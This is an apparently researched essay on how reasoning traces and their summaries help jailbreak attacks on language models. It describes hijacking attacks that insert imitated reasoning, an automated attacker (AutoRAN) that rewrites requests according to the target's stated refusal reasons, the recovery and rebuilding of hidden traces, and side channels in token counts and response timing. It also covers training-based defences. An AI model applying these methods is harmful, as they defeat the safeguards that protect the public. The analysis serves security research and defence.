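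The comparison within the API test is more informative, because the researchers treated all the models alike. The attack was far less effective on o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released about two months after the study appeared. OpenAI had ample opportunity to prepare for the attack, since the paper was also the team's report to its early-access programme. The newer models may have become better at detecting such attacks in general, or only this one. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues combined the attack with extra instructions sent through a channel meant for application developers, the success rate rose to as much as 38% on o3 and 56% on o4-mini, so at least part of the protection was specific to the original form of the attack.

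GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model tested in these papers, though on a different set of 50 harmful requests. Li and colleagues report success rates of 36% for the hijacking attack and 54% for their own method, which searches automatically for better imitation text. They built the search options from reasoning they had obtained from o1 with the older attack. Reasoning from a 2024 model therefore still helped attack its successor, and OpenAI couldn't make that reasoning private again by changing what its later models display. All of these tests predate GPT-6.2 Astra.

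### Training models to resist it

Other researchers have used the attack to test defences on small open-weight models trained on R1's outputs. These models are hard to defend because their original safety training was weak and the attack text came from R1 itself.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, found that the attack succeeded every time on three such models. Their defence teaches a model to judge its own answers:

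1. The model answers a set of harmful and harmless requests.
2. A stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, writes a critique of each answer and a verdict on whether it is safe.
3. The researchers train the model to produce these critiques and verdicts.
4. They then use reinforcement learning, with rewards for safe answers to harmful requests and for helpful answers to harmless ones.

Training the models to judge answers lowered the attack's success rate only to between 90% and 94%, and reinforcement learning alone lowered it only to between 94% and 96%. Combining the two lowered the rate to 38%, 62% and 64% on the three models. The attack still succeeded 78% to 98% of the time on models trained with two earlier methods followed by the same reinforcement learning.

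The best-defended models gave harmful answers to at most 0.3% of plainly worded harmful requests, so a model can look almost perfectly safe on an ordinary test and still give harmful answers more than half the time when a request includes imitated reasoning. The model that best resisted imitated reasoning, with harmful answers 38% of the time, also became worse at mathematics. It solved 60.0% of problems from a school competition when given 16 tries at each, down from 83.3%. Other versions of that model lost about as much after reinforcement learning, so learning to judge answers probably wasn't the cause.

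*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related defence, which trains a model to recover after its reasoning becomes unsafe. A monitoring model marks where this happens in the reasoning trace. Training then restarts from that point and rewards the model for still reaching a safe answer. On the R1 part of the attack set, the share of safe responses rose from 0% to 23.5% for one small model and to 37% for another. The best earlier defence tested reached 10.5%.

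Neither defence relies on secrecy, since the attack text already contained reasoning from R1. They therefore usefully complement hiding reasoning, which can't protect a model from text that is already public. But both teams tested against fixed attack text not adapted to the new training, so an attacker who could keep rewriting it would probably do better than these figures suggest.

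## How much a visible trace adds to what a refusal already reveals

An attacker learns something from every refusal, even a one-line apology. In *AutoRAN*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a displayed trace adds by running the same attack on the same models with the trace visible and with it hidden. The attack succeeded slightly less often with the trace hidden, but it succeeded so often in both conditions that a large difference could hardly have appeared.

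### The same attack with the trace hidden

AutoRAN automates the attack with a small open-weight model that rarely refuses requests. This model writes each attempt and scores the target's answer from 1 to 10 on how fully it fulfils the harmful request. The attack ends when an answer scores at least 7, or after ten attempts. Each attempt starts a new conversation, so the target can't take earlier attempts into account.

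The first attempt contains imitated reasoning, which the small model writes without having seen any from the target. What it does next depends on what the target returns:

1. After a refusal without reasoning, the attacker drops the attempt and starts again with a different framing.
2. After a refusal with reasoning, it looks for the concern the target named and adds text to answer it.
3. After an answer that falls short, it makes the aim of the request clearer.

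When the trace is hidden, the attacker has no stated concern to answer, so it has to start again after every refusal. Liang and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using three public collections of harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the final answers. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and the size of each collection.

| Model | Requests | Successes with trace | Successes without | Queries with trace | Queries without |
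|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | AdvBench | 50 of 50 (100%) | 48 of 50 (96%) | 1.70 | 1.86 |
| o4-mini | StrongReject | 52 of 54 (96.3%) | 51 of 54 (94.4%) | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| o4-mini | HarmBench | 50 of 50 (100%) | 48 of 50 (96%) | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AdvBench | 48 of 50 (96%) | 46 of 50 (92%) | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | StrongReject | 51 of 54 (94.4%) | 49 of 54 (90.7%) | 1.56 | 1.76 |
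| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | HarmBench | 46 of 50 (92%) | 43 of 50 (86%) | 1.76 | 1.98 |

On HarmBench, two fewer attacks succeeded against o4-mini when the trace was hidden, and three fewer against Claude. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change in attack success rate from hiding the trace runs from a 4-point increase to a 13-point decrease for o4-mini, and from a 7-point increase to a 19-point decrease for Claude.

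The six comparisons are more convincing together. The attack succeeded on 297 of 308 requests with the trace and 285 without it, a drop of 3.9 percentage points (margin of error about 3.6). In all six, removing the trace lowered the success rate and raised the number of queries. The two models faced the same requests, so the evidence isn't quite as strong as six separate experiments would be, but the trace probably helped the attack a little.

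Another result in the paper is a reason for caution even about that. To check how stable their results were, Liang and colleagues attacked o4-mini again with the trace visible, using a fresh sample of requests. For HarmBench they report an average of 97.0% over two runs, with a standard deviation of 1.41 points, so the individual runs came to 96% and 98%. Both are below the 100% in the main comparison, and the lower one equals the result with the trace hidden.

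The trace didn't save many queries either. Without it, successful attacks took 5% to 15% more on average. These averages exclude requests on which the attack failed, so they somewhat understate the difference. If o4-mini's two HarmBench failures each used all ten attempts, the average over all 50 requests was (48 × 1.82 + 20) / 50, or about 2.15, compared with 1.60 when the trace was visible. That is an increase of a third, much smaller than the sevenfold difference in the toy calculation.

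Some of the failures may not have been refusals. When the trace was visible, the attacker's own model counted every attack on Claude as a success and stopped, but GPT-4o later rejected four of the HarmBench answers. Weaker answers that the attacker accepted too soon could therefore explain part of the difference between four failures and seven.

### Using the trace and needing it

Liang and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about how much the trace matters. They report that 14 of the 50 successful HarmBench attacks on o4-mini (28%) used the reasoning in a refusal, and they say in an appendix that many attacks on the more robust models would fail if those traces were hidden. But when they hid the traces, only two of the 50 attacks failed.

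The two results are compatible, because an attacker can use a trace without needing it. The 28% are attacks in which the attacker read a refusal's reasoning before succeeding. The figure doesn't show whether those attacks would have succeeded without the trace, but the appendix treats them as if they would have failed.

An attacker who can't see the trace can start again, which was a good option against o4-mini. On HarmBench, 31 of the 50 attacks succeeded at the first attempt. The other 19 requests were presumably harder, but even if each new start had only a 20% chance of success, at least one of nine more would succeed 87% of the time (1 − 0.8⁹). That is close to what happened, since at least 12 of the 14 attacks that had used a trace apparently succeeded without one.

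Across all three collections and both models, about 51 successful attacks used the reasoning from a refusal. Hiding that reasoning reduced the number of successes by 12, so about three-quarters of these attacks didn't need it. This estimate is rough because some requests could have succeeded or failed by chance in the second run.

The traces may also have told the attacker little that it couldn't guess. The paper's own example of a useful hint is a remark about "ensuring all guidance aligns with ethical guidelines". Anyone who asks a chatbot for something harmful can expect an objection on ethical grounds. A trace that named a particular phrase in the request, like "this week's" in the crossword case, would be harder to do without. (OpenAI doesn't release o4-mini's raw traces, so the attacker was presumably reading summaries.)

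In the attack by Liang and colleagues, imitated reasoning written by a small model mattered far more than the target model's own trace. Without the imitated reasoning, the attack's success rate on AdvBench fell to 12% for o4-mini, 8% for o3 and 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing o4-mini's own trace lowered the rate for that model only to 96%.

### Little room for improvement

AutoRAN succeeded on 96% of the HarmBench requests against o4-mini without the trace and on 100% with it. The trace couldn't have added more than those four points, so this comparison can't show how much it helps an attacker.

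The trace's effect looks larger when measured by failures than by success rates. Across the six comparisons, 23 attacks failed without the trace and 11 failed with it, so the trace seems to have prevented about half of the failures. It raised the attacker's odds of success from about 12 to 1 to about 27 to 1, slightly more than double.

If the same doubling applied to a well-defended model on which the attack succeeds 5% of the time, showing the trace would raise the success rate to about 10%, an increase a company would care about. But the experiment doesn't show that the effect would carry over to such a model. Its trace might reveal reasons for refusing that are more useful to an attacker, or reasons that no rewording can overcome.

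Liang and colleagues had a more suitable target. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on examples of their own attack, which lowered the success rate from 100% to 8%. The hardened model still had weaknesses. When they trained a similar version on four framings and attacked it with four unfamiliar ones, the attack succeeded between 86% and 92% of the time. A useful trace could have made a large difference to the 8% success rate, but the paper reports no test on that model with the trace hidden.

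In another defence, Liang and colleagues added four strict instructions to the system prompt, and the attack's success rate on AdvBench fell from 96% to 8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 100% to 20% for Qwen3-8B. One instruction told the model not to expose its ethical deliberations in its reasoning. The other three told it to put safety before helpfulness, to refuse exploitable material even when the user claimed an educational purpose, and to be suspicious of the kinds of story the attack relied on. Because the instructions were added together, these results don't show how much hiding the deliberations helped.

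Since the researchers tested all four instructions together, we can't attribute the improvement to hiding. Stricter rules probably caused most of it, because hiding Claude's entire trace produced a drop of only four points on the same collection, compared with 88 points here. The models also refused more than twice as many harmless requests as before (22.1% instead of 9.6% for Claude), which is a typical effect of stricter rules.

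AutoRAN may also be less effective than Liang and colleagues' results suggest. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran it on 100 HarmBench requests. It succeeded on 69% of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 61% with Grok 3 Mini, 47% with o4-mini and only 5% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The o4-mini rate is less than half of what Liang and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues were comparing AutoRAN with their own attack, so they had less reason to make it perform well, and they judged success differently. At any of these rates, a test with and without traces would have been much more informative than at the rate Liang and colleagues reported, but Zhao and colleagues didn't vary what the attacker could see.

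When nearly every attack succeeds, the effort an attack takes is a better measure than the success rate. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. A trace that cut those 7 hours to 5 would help an attacker without changing the success rate. AutoRAN's query counts also measure effort, but when an attack needs fewer than two queries, the count can hardly fall further.

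### A test that found a much larger effect

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) also compared attacks with and without visible reasoning. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries, while those who also saw its reasoning needed a few dozen. Attackers who saw the answers and the probabilities the model assigned to its words needed about a hundred.

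They explain this with a formula for the number of queries, *N*:

*N* ≥ log₂(1/*ε*) / *I*

Here *I* is the number of bits each reply reveals about what the attacker wants to know, and *ε* is the chance of failure the attacker will tolerate. For a 1% chance of failure, log₂(1/*ε*) is about 6.6. If each reply reveals 0.01 bits, the attacker needs at least 664 queries. Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that extra signals such as the trace add about half a bit per reply, which would reduce the minimum to about 13 queries.

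The formula isn't a valid lower bound in general. Suppose the attacker wants to know the result of a coin toss, and one reply reveals it. Then *I* is 1, and the formula gives a minimum of seven queries, although one is enough.

Kaneko and Baldwin's measure, *I*, also fits jailbreaks badly. For jailbreaks, it estimates how much information a reply gives the attacker about whether the attempt succeeded. A safety classifier judges success from the response, so the answer already determines the result and, in principle, the trace can't add anything to *I*. The trace can only help the attacker decide what to change, which *I* doesn't measure.

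That leaves the query counts themselves, which are real measurements but hard to apply to today's reasoning models:

- DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the seven models with built-in reasoning of the kind discussed here. GPT-4o-mini and three OLMo 2 models reasoned because the researchers told them to think step by step. If they did so only when the attacker could see the result, the reasoning itself may have made them easier to jailbreak, whether or not anyone read it.
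- The headline figures combine jailbreaks with attempts to extract a system prompt and to recover text that a model was supposed to have forgotten. In both of those, a trace could simply contain the secret.
- A thousand queries is a surprisingly high starting point. One of the attacks was PAIR, which often needs fewer than 20 in other tests, without any trace. Some of the gap may come from the stricter goal here, which was to reach a set probability of success.

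The result is still useful to weigh against AutoRAN's. Feedback can save many attempts when an attacker would otherwise need hundreds, but very few when the second attempt usually works. The attacker also has to use the feedback. Kaneko and Baldwin found that attacks that only paraphrased the request, without learning from the replies, didn't follow the predicted pattern.

Both experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier. The evidence on models released in 2026 comes from attacks that didn't use a trace, which show how much an attacker can achieve without one.

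### Attacks that never read the reasons

Some attacks learn only from the target's replies. Ying, Zhang and colleagues reported one in February 2025, in *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*. It succeeded 82% of the time on o1 and 92% of the time on DeepSeek-R1, and it didn't use the full trace that R1 displayed.

Zhao and colleagues' own attack used slightly more information. It drew on the target's replies, a score for how far the target had complied, and the length of its reasoning, but not its stated reasons for refusing. Its success rate was between 94% and 100% on the four commercial models. On Claude 4 Sonnet it was 94%, compared with 5% for AutoRAN, an attack built to exploit stated reasons. The choice of attack seems to matter far more than whether the attacker can read why the model refused.

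An attacker can prepare the whole attack without contacting the target model. In *BRAINWASHEDLLM*, Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav (2026) trained a small model on their own machine to produce harmful reasoning, then gave that reasoning to four larger open-weight models. With five tries per request, the attack succeeded on 74% to 98% of requests, compared with 20% to 48% without the reasoning.

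The researchers also tried two attacks that do learn from the target, including the one by Kuo and colleagues. These did at most 16 points better, and no better on one of the four models. But each attack used its own set of requests, which may explain part of the gap. The method works by placing text where the target's own reasoning begins. That is easy with an open-weight model, but closed services can prevent it, so the results don't show that a closed model would be equally vulnerable.

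The easiest attack is to reuse a published jailbreak. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The model refused every harmful request when they asked directly, but a public jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked every time without changes. They estimate that this attack took about 15 minutes, while two others took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

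DeepSeek displays this model's raw trace, but hiding it would have made no difference to the public jailbreak. The trace could still be harmful, because an attacker might need it once DeepSeek has fixed the known jailbreaks.

Published jailbreaks do much worse against services that add a separate filter. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 25 harmful biology questions to test a range of attacks against the filter that Anthropic runs alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Most attacks got almost nothing past it. Some complicated ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time, but the model then lost about a third of its ability, so its answers were less useful.

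*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes the one attack that combined a high success rate with little loss of ability. The only feedback it needed was whether the filter had flagged each attempt, but it took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filter and 800,000 against OpenAI's.

As with the padding attack, one bit of feedback per query was enough for an attacker who could send enough queries. A company would probably ban an ordinary account long before it sent that many, and nobody has shown that a reasoning trace would reduce the number needed. The filter is separate from the model, so the model's trace may not explain why the filter blocked a query.

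### What ordinary replies are worth on harder targets

Feedback can help an attacker a lot when the attack doesn't already succeed most of the time. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that fixed attack templates worked on the open-weight model Phi-4-reasoning 30% of the time (95% interval 22% to 40%). An attacker model trained by trial and error against the same target succeeded 97% of the time (91% to 99%). Training an attacker takes much more work than copying a template, so feedback doesn't account for all of the 67-point difference.

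The same study tested two defences. One reduced the trained attacker's success rate to 0%. The other stopped every attack that used the fixed templates, but the trained attacker still succeeded 15.3% of the time. A company that had tested only the templates would have thought the two defences equally safe.

The best evidence on well-defended models comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which tested three recent Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. The attacker saw only the text of the models' replies. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

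| Target | Search guided by replies | One rewritten request, no feedback | Fixed disguises, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 0.17% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | Not tested |

The guided search did about 12 times as well as the single rewritten request on Fable 5, nearly three times as well on Opus 4.8, and hardly better on Fable 5.1. So the value of feedback varies a lot even between models from the same company. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which makes that result harder to compare with the others.

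These gaps probably overstate how much the replies helped, because the search also got more tries. It could explore several versions of each request over three rounds, while the single rewriting got one chance. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), only 1.7% of attempts on GPT-5.4 worked, but three of the five harmful requests succeeded at least once. Five requests are far too few for a reliable rate, but any attack with many tries gets some benefit from repetition, even if it learns nothing from earlier tries.

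The timing of the successes in Franco's search on the two Fable models supports the same conclusion. About half of them came in the first round. The attacker in such a search normally writes the first round before seeing any reply from the target, so feedback can't explain those successes.

The models also differed in how often they returned an empty reply, which gave the attacker nothing to read. Fable 5 did so on 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, the guided search succeeded at similar rates on all three models (9.7% on Fable 5, 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1). Much of Fable 5's advantage against the search therefore came from not answering. Franco's figures don't show whether the empty replies only blocked those attempts or also left the attacker with less information for the next round.

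## What still leaks from summaries and hidden reasoning

A summary leaves out most of a model's reasoning, but an attacker may need only one sentence to learn why the model refused.

### What survives when a trace gets shorter

After a refusal, an attacker would like to know which concern caused it, whether the model raised that concern immediately or only after starting work, and how sure the model was. The concern indicates what to change in the request, and the model's certainty indicates whether a small change might be enough.

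Suppose a reader sends the puzzle magazine's chatbot a completed grid for sudoku number 212, a prize puzzle, and asks whether it is right. The model refuses after writing this trace:

> The reader has filled in the whole grid and wants me to check it. They did the solving themselves, so I may not be solving it for them. Row four has two sevens, so there's a mistake. But this is puzzle 212, and entries close on Friday. If I point out the mistake, I'm helping with an open competition. Could I just say whether the grid is right? That would still help. With last month's puzzle I could go through it row by row. The rule mentions solving, not checking, so I'm not certain it covers this, but I think I should refuse.

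A service might shorten it to this:

> The reader wants a sudoku grid checked. Entries for this puzzle close on Friday, so I should refuse to help.

The summary is about a fifth as long as the full trace. It leaves out the mistake in row four, which a filter should remove anyway. It also leaves out that the model was inclined to help at first and wasn't sure the rule applied. But it keeps the closing date, so the reader knows to resend the grid without naming the puzzle. With the full trace, the reader could also have argued that checking a grid isn't solving it.

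A summary is likely to keep the reason for a refusal because its purpose is to explain how the model reached its answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes how a model trained to write only as much reasoning as its task needs may leave out information that a safety monitor needs. Shortening the reasoning hinders an attacker less than it hinders a monitor, because the attacker is looking for the reason for the refusal, which a good summary includes.

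Let *K* stand for the concerns behind a refusal, *T* for the raw trace and *B* for the summary. If the model that writes the summary knows nothing about *K* beyond what the trace contains, then

*I*(*K*; *B*) ≤ *I*(*K*; *T*) ≤ *H*(*K*)

Here *H*(*K*) is how uncertain the attacker is about the concerns after the refusal, and *I* is how much reading the text reduces that uncertainty. So a summary cannot reveal more about a refusal than the raw trace. But the toy calculation had only 56 possible sets of three concerns, which makes *H*(*K*) log₂ 56, or about 5.8 bits. A summary that lists the three concerns removes all of that uncertainty, and a summary one-fifth as long as the trace has plenty of room for the list.

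A summary's specificity therefore matters more than its length. An attacker learns almost nothing new from "The request conflicts with the rules." If a summary of the same length named one unanswered concern each time, the attacker in the toy calculation would succeed on the fourth attempt.

Anthropic noted in its documentation for the Claude 4 models that the first few lines of the summarized thinking are more detailed, which it considered particularly helpful for prompt engineering, or wording instructions to a model. An attacker who rewords a refused request is doing much the same thing. If a model considers its rules first, its safety reasoning would appear in the most detailed part of the summary.

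### Which attackers were already reading summaries

Much of the evidence about displayed reasoning comes from models that showed only a summary of it. The table shows what attackers could read in the two main studies (the hijacking experiments and AutoRAN).

| Attack | Target | Reasoning the attackers could read |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | o1, o1-pro | Summary |
| Hijacking | o3-mini | None |
| Hijacking | DeepSeek-R1 | Raw trace |
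| Hijacking | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Probably the raw trace |
| AutoRAN | o3, o4-mini | Almost certainly a summary |
| AutoRAN | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Raw trace |
| AutoRAN | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Raw trace or summary, depending on the date |

Kuo and colleagues print two sample fragments of o1's displayed safety reasoning. In one, o1 quotes the phrase "modern strategies" from the request and writes that asking for these could lead to harmful instructions. In the other, it identifies the type of content, states that policy strictly prohibits it and concludes that it must refuse. These summaries would help an attacker diagnose a refusal because they reveal the concern, the wording that raised it and, in the second case, how firm the decision was. Two samples can't show how often o1's summaries were this explicit.

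Liang and colleagues don't say what kind of reasoning they got from o4-mini, but the text they quote begins "I'm developing", much like the "I'm confirming" in o1's summaries. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash through AI Studio, so what they saw depends on whether they tested it before or after Google switched to summaries there.

AutoRAN is weak evidence of how much a summary helps an attacker compared with a raw trace, because it tested the two on different models. When Liang and colleagues hid the reasoning, the attack lost five successes on o4-mini, which shows a summary, and seven on Claude, which shows a raw trace, out of 154 requests each. Taken at face value, those losses would make a summary about 70% as useful to an attacker as a raw trace.

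That comparison is only suggestive. The results for the two models differ by two requests, and the attack succeeded so often on both that neither kind of display could have made much difference. The models also come from different companies, with different safety training and ways of explaining a refusal. The results could look the same even if Claude's raw traces contained few useful hints and o4-mini's summaries kept nearly all of a more revealing trace.

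Researchers who collect reasoning from several services face the same difficulty. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* warns that the reasoning some providers expose is a paraphrase of a hidden trace. A difference between two models may therefore come from how a service summarises its model's reasoning rather than from the reasoning itself.

### Hidden traces compared with their summaries

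Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they had recovered hidden traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, using attacks that stopped working after the team disclosed them to the companies.

The Claude models' hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) found a median ratio of about 4.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, calculated from the token counts the service reported.

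These ratios may not apply to refusals. A model that refuses quickly might write only 300 tokens of reasoning. Even at a ratio of five, the summary would have 60 tokens, enough to give a clear reason in two or three sentences. A service might also display such a short trace in full, as Anthropic planned to do at first.

Panfilov and colleagues then compared summaries with recovered traces on problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. They had 18 pairs from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. A language model flagged possible mismatches, and the researchers checked every pair by hand.

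In nine of the 18 Claude traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it, apparently because it remembered the problem. In eight of these, the summary also gave the answer first. In the ninth, the model introduced its calculation with "Let me verify by computing", but the summary had "Let me set up coordinates". A reader of that summary could easily think the model had found the answer through the calculation, when it was only checking an answer it already had.

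The researchers describe two other mismatches:

- In one Claude trace, the model half-remembered a value for an area and put a question mark after it. The summary gave the value as a fact, then gave the correct one two sentences later.
- For one GPT-5.6 Sol trace, the summary covered only the end of the reasoning, where the model was deciding how to present the answer. It contained no mathematics, although the trace was full of it.

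If summaries of refusals worked the same way, attackers would usually learn what the model decided but could be misled about how sure it was or in what order it reasoned. A summary of only the last part might even be useful to an attacker, since a trace that ends in refusal probably has the decision near the end. But these were mathematics problems, with nothing for the filter to remove, so we can't infer from them how a service summarises a refusal. A company may also give the summarising model special instructions about safety reasoning.

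The sample is also small. Eight out of nine is 89%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to almost 100%. The eight aren't a reason to trust summaries too much, because the paper's main text has another Claude example whose summary starts with the working and leaves out the remembered answer that came before it. Panfilov and colleagues also report a considerable number of unfaithful summaries.

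The researchers had no original traces to check their recovered text against. For most problems, its length closely matched the token count the companies reported, which suggests that little was missing. But a matching length can't rule out small changes in wording, and some of the mismatches depend on a single phrase or a question mark.

A summary might also help an attacker more than the raw trace would, because many of the recovered GPT traces were clipped, repetitive and hard to follow, with some passages close to nonsense. The summary couldn't contain more information about the refusal than the trace, but a person might learn more from it if it were written in clear sentences.

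### Rebuilding a trace from the answer

A rival company can train a model on useful reasoning without recovering the original. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov showed this in March 2026 with what they call trace inversion:

1. They collected questions, reasoning traces and answers from a model whose traces anyone can read.
2. They shortened these traces to resemble a commercial service's summaries.
3. They trained another model to write a full trace from the question, the summary and the answer. A second version worked without the summary.
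4. They gave this model the answers and summaries of the model they wanted to copy, and trained a student model on the traces it wrote.

A small Llama model solved 52.4% of the problems in a standard mathematics test after training on reasoning traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's output, compared with 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers alone. Hiding a trace therefore gives a company only limited protection against distillation.

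The success of distillation doesn't show that an attacker could recover a model's reason for refusing. Zhang and colleagues wanted reasoning that teaches a student model, and they state that it doesn't have to match what the original model wrote. Their rebuilt traces sometimes worked better than real ones because they lacked the false starts. A student model can learn mathematics from any sound route to the right answer, but an attacker needs the actual reason for the refusal.

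DeepSeek-R1's real traces are available, so it is possible to measure how closely the method's traces resemble them. The realistic version of the method, which learned from a much weaker model, scored 52.8 out of 100 for shared words with a summary and 49.0 without one. An ordinary model that was just asked to write a trace scored 35.4 with a summary and 37.6 without one. Texts about the same problem share many words, so a score near 50 doesn't mean that half of the reasoning was correct.

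The summary added only 3.8 points, which suggests that most of the rebuilt trace came from the question and the answer, though Zhang and colleagues think the score understates how much summaries help. Unlike a worked answer to a mathematics problem, which contains many of the steps, a one-line apology contains none. In the toy calculation, all 56 sets of concerns could lead to the same apology. A rebuilt trace could present any one of them convincingly, but if all were equally likely, it would be right one time in 56.

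Rebuilding a trace also can't add information about a particular refusal, because it uses only what the attacker already has, which is the request, the refusal and perhaps a summary. If the summary includes the model's reason for refusing, the attacker doesn't need a longer version. Otherwise, the rebuilt trace contains a guess based on how other models tend to reason. That guess could still be better than chance, because models often object to similar things. The experiments covered mathematics, science and programming, so they don't show how accurate it would be.

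Rebuilt traces might be more useful for imitation, which doesn't require the true reason. But AutoRAN's small attacking model wrote effective imitations without seeing any of the target's reasoning, so an attacker may gain little from rebuilding the traces.

### What an attacker can learn without any text

A service that shows no reasoning may still reveal whether the model reasoned, how much it wrote and how long it took.

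Liang and colleagues programmed AutoRAN to treat a refusal without a reasoning trace as a sign that the target had strongly rejected the attempt. That inference works only if the service shows reasoning for some refusals and not others, because a trace that is always missing can't indicate how strongly the target refused.

An attacker who saw o3-mini's "None" display could conclude that OpenAI's service had treated the request as dangerous. Seeing whether the trace is hidden gives the attacker at most one bit per attempt, and less when one outcome is rare. If a service hid the trace for one refusal in ten, the attacker would learn 0.47 bits on average. In the toy calculation, the attacker needed 5.8 bits to identify the concerns, and repeating the same request wouldn't supply the rest.

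Developers can often learn the length of hidden reasoning from their bill. Anthropic charges them for every token the model writes while thinking, not for the shorter summary, so the billed token count won't match the visible text. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used OpenAI's reported token counts to calculate the length of traces they couldn't read.

Length can indicate how a model's reasoning went. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports trace lengths for counting tasks at or beyond the limit of what the models could handle. The median trace had about 2,100 tokens when the answer was right, 2,700 when it was wrong and 6,400 when the model gave no answer, usually because it reached the token limit. The first two figures are too close for the length of a single trace to reliably show whether the answer was right, but someone who saw 6,400 tokens could be fairly sure that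 something had gone wrong.

When a model refuses, short reasoning would suggest that it rejected the request immediately, and long reasoning that it considered helping. The attack by Zhao and colleagues used the length of the target's reasoning as feedback, though nobody has measured how much this feedback contributed.

An attacker would benefit most if the trace's length changed steadily as the request improved. If each concern added 100 tokens, for example, the attacker could work out from the length how many concerns were left. In the toy calculation, knowing that number alone saved the attacker most of the attempts. Real traces vary in length even when the request stays the same, so the attacker would have to repeat each attempt several times and average the lengths.

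A company can't easily hide these counts, because customers need them to check what they owe. It could round them to the nearest thousand, or charge nothing for refused requests and leave out the count. Removing the count may not be enough, though, because Anthropic also sends developers the encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Encryption usually hides a text's content but not its length, so the size of the copy could still reveal the approximate length of the reasoning unless the company adds padding.

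Response time is a rougher guide to the length of the reasoning. If a model writes 100 tokens per second, it takes two seconds to refuse after 200 tokens of reasoning and eight seconds after 800. An attacker could probably notice that difference from timing alone. Delays caused by other users would hide smaller differences, but averaging repeated attempts helps. If those delays typically varied by three seconds, the average of 36 attempts would vary by only half a second (3/√36).

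A decade after the first fix for the padding attack, researchers were still finding usable timing differences, which suggests that companies shouldn't ignore timing. A service could make every refusal take equally long, but only by delaying the quick ones. That seems like a big drawback, since timing can suggest how readily a model refused but not why.

### Reading an open-weight model instead

An attacker who can't read a closed model's reasoning can send the same request to an open-weight model and read its reasoning to see why it refuses. No company can prevent this, but it helps the attacker only if the two models refuse for the same reasons.

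Liang and colleagues argue that reasoning models share a high-level structure, such as breaking a task into a few main steps. That would explain why imitated reasoning from one model works on another. But their argument is about how models carry out a task, and two models could plan an essay the same way even if one of them would refuse to write it.

Some evidence suggests that particular models resemble each other closely. When Panfilov and colleagues started the reasoning of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, with a short fragment of Claude's, Kimi K3 then reasoned and answered more like Claude. In some cases, its visible answer was almost identical to Claude's. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the example they print is a physics problem, so it isn't direct evidence about refusals.

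But in the hijacking study, which has the best evidence on refusals, o1 refused almost every request, while DeepSeek-R1 usually helped without any attack. An attacker who turned to R1 would therefore mostly have received the harmful answer, with no objection to read. That might make attacking o1 unnecessary unless they needed a more capable model.

Models also differ in how openly they reason about safety. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases where a model changes the message of a source text it should stay faithful to. In 65.1% of cases, and 96.7% of those involving sensitive safety and social topics, Claude's reasoning included arguments that the source was misinformation. GPT-4o most often discussed the document's structure and never mentioned that it was departing from the text. DeepSeek's behaviour depended much more on the system prompt.

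These cases suggest that someone who learned to interpret one company's traces could misread another's, though none of them was a refusal and GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model in the sense used here. An attacker who used an open-weight model as a guide might get a clear explanation that was unrelated to why the closed model refused.

OpenAI's open-weight models might be a better guide to its closed ones, because the same company trained both. But even a model that closely matched a closed one wouldn't have the rules an operator adds in a system prompt. In the sudoku case, an open-weight model on the reader's computer would have no information about the magazine's competitions, so it would point out the two sevens in row four.

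Attackers can see the probability an open-weight model assigns to each token, which no displayed trace shows. Liang and colleagues used these probabilities to compare plain harmful requests with AutoRAN's versions of them on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. They calculated how likely the model was to write the opening of a typical safety discussion, and how likely it was to write an opening that went straight to the task. With AutoRAN's version, the average probability per token fell from about 43% to 8% for the safety opening and rose from about 2% to 41% for the task opening.

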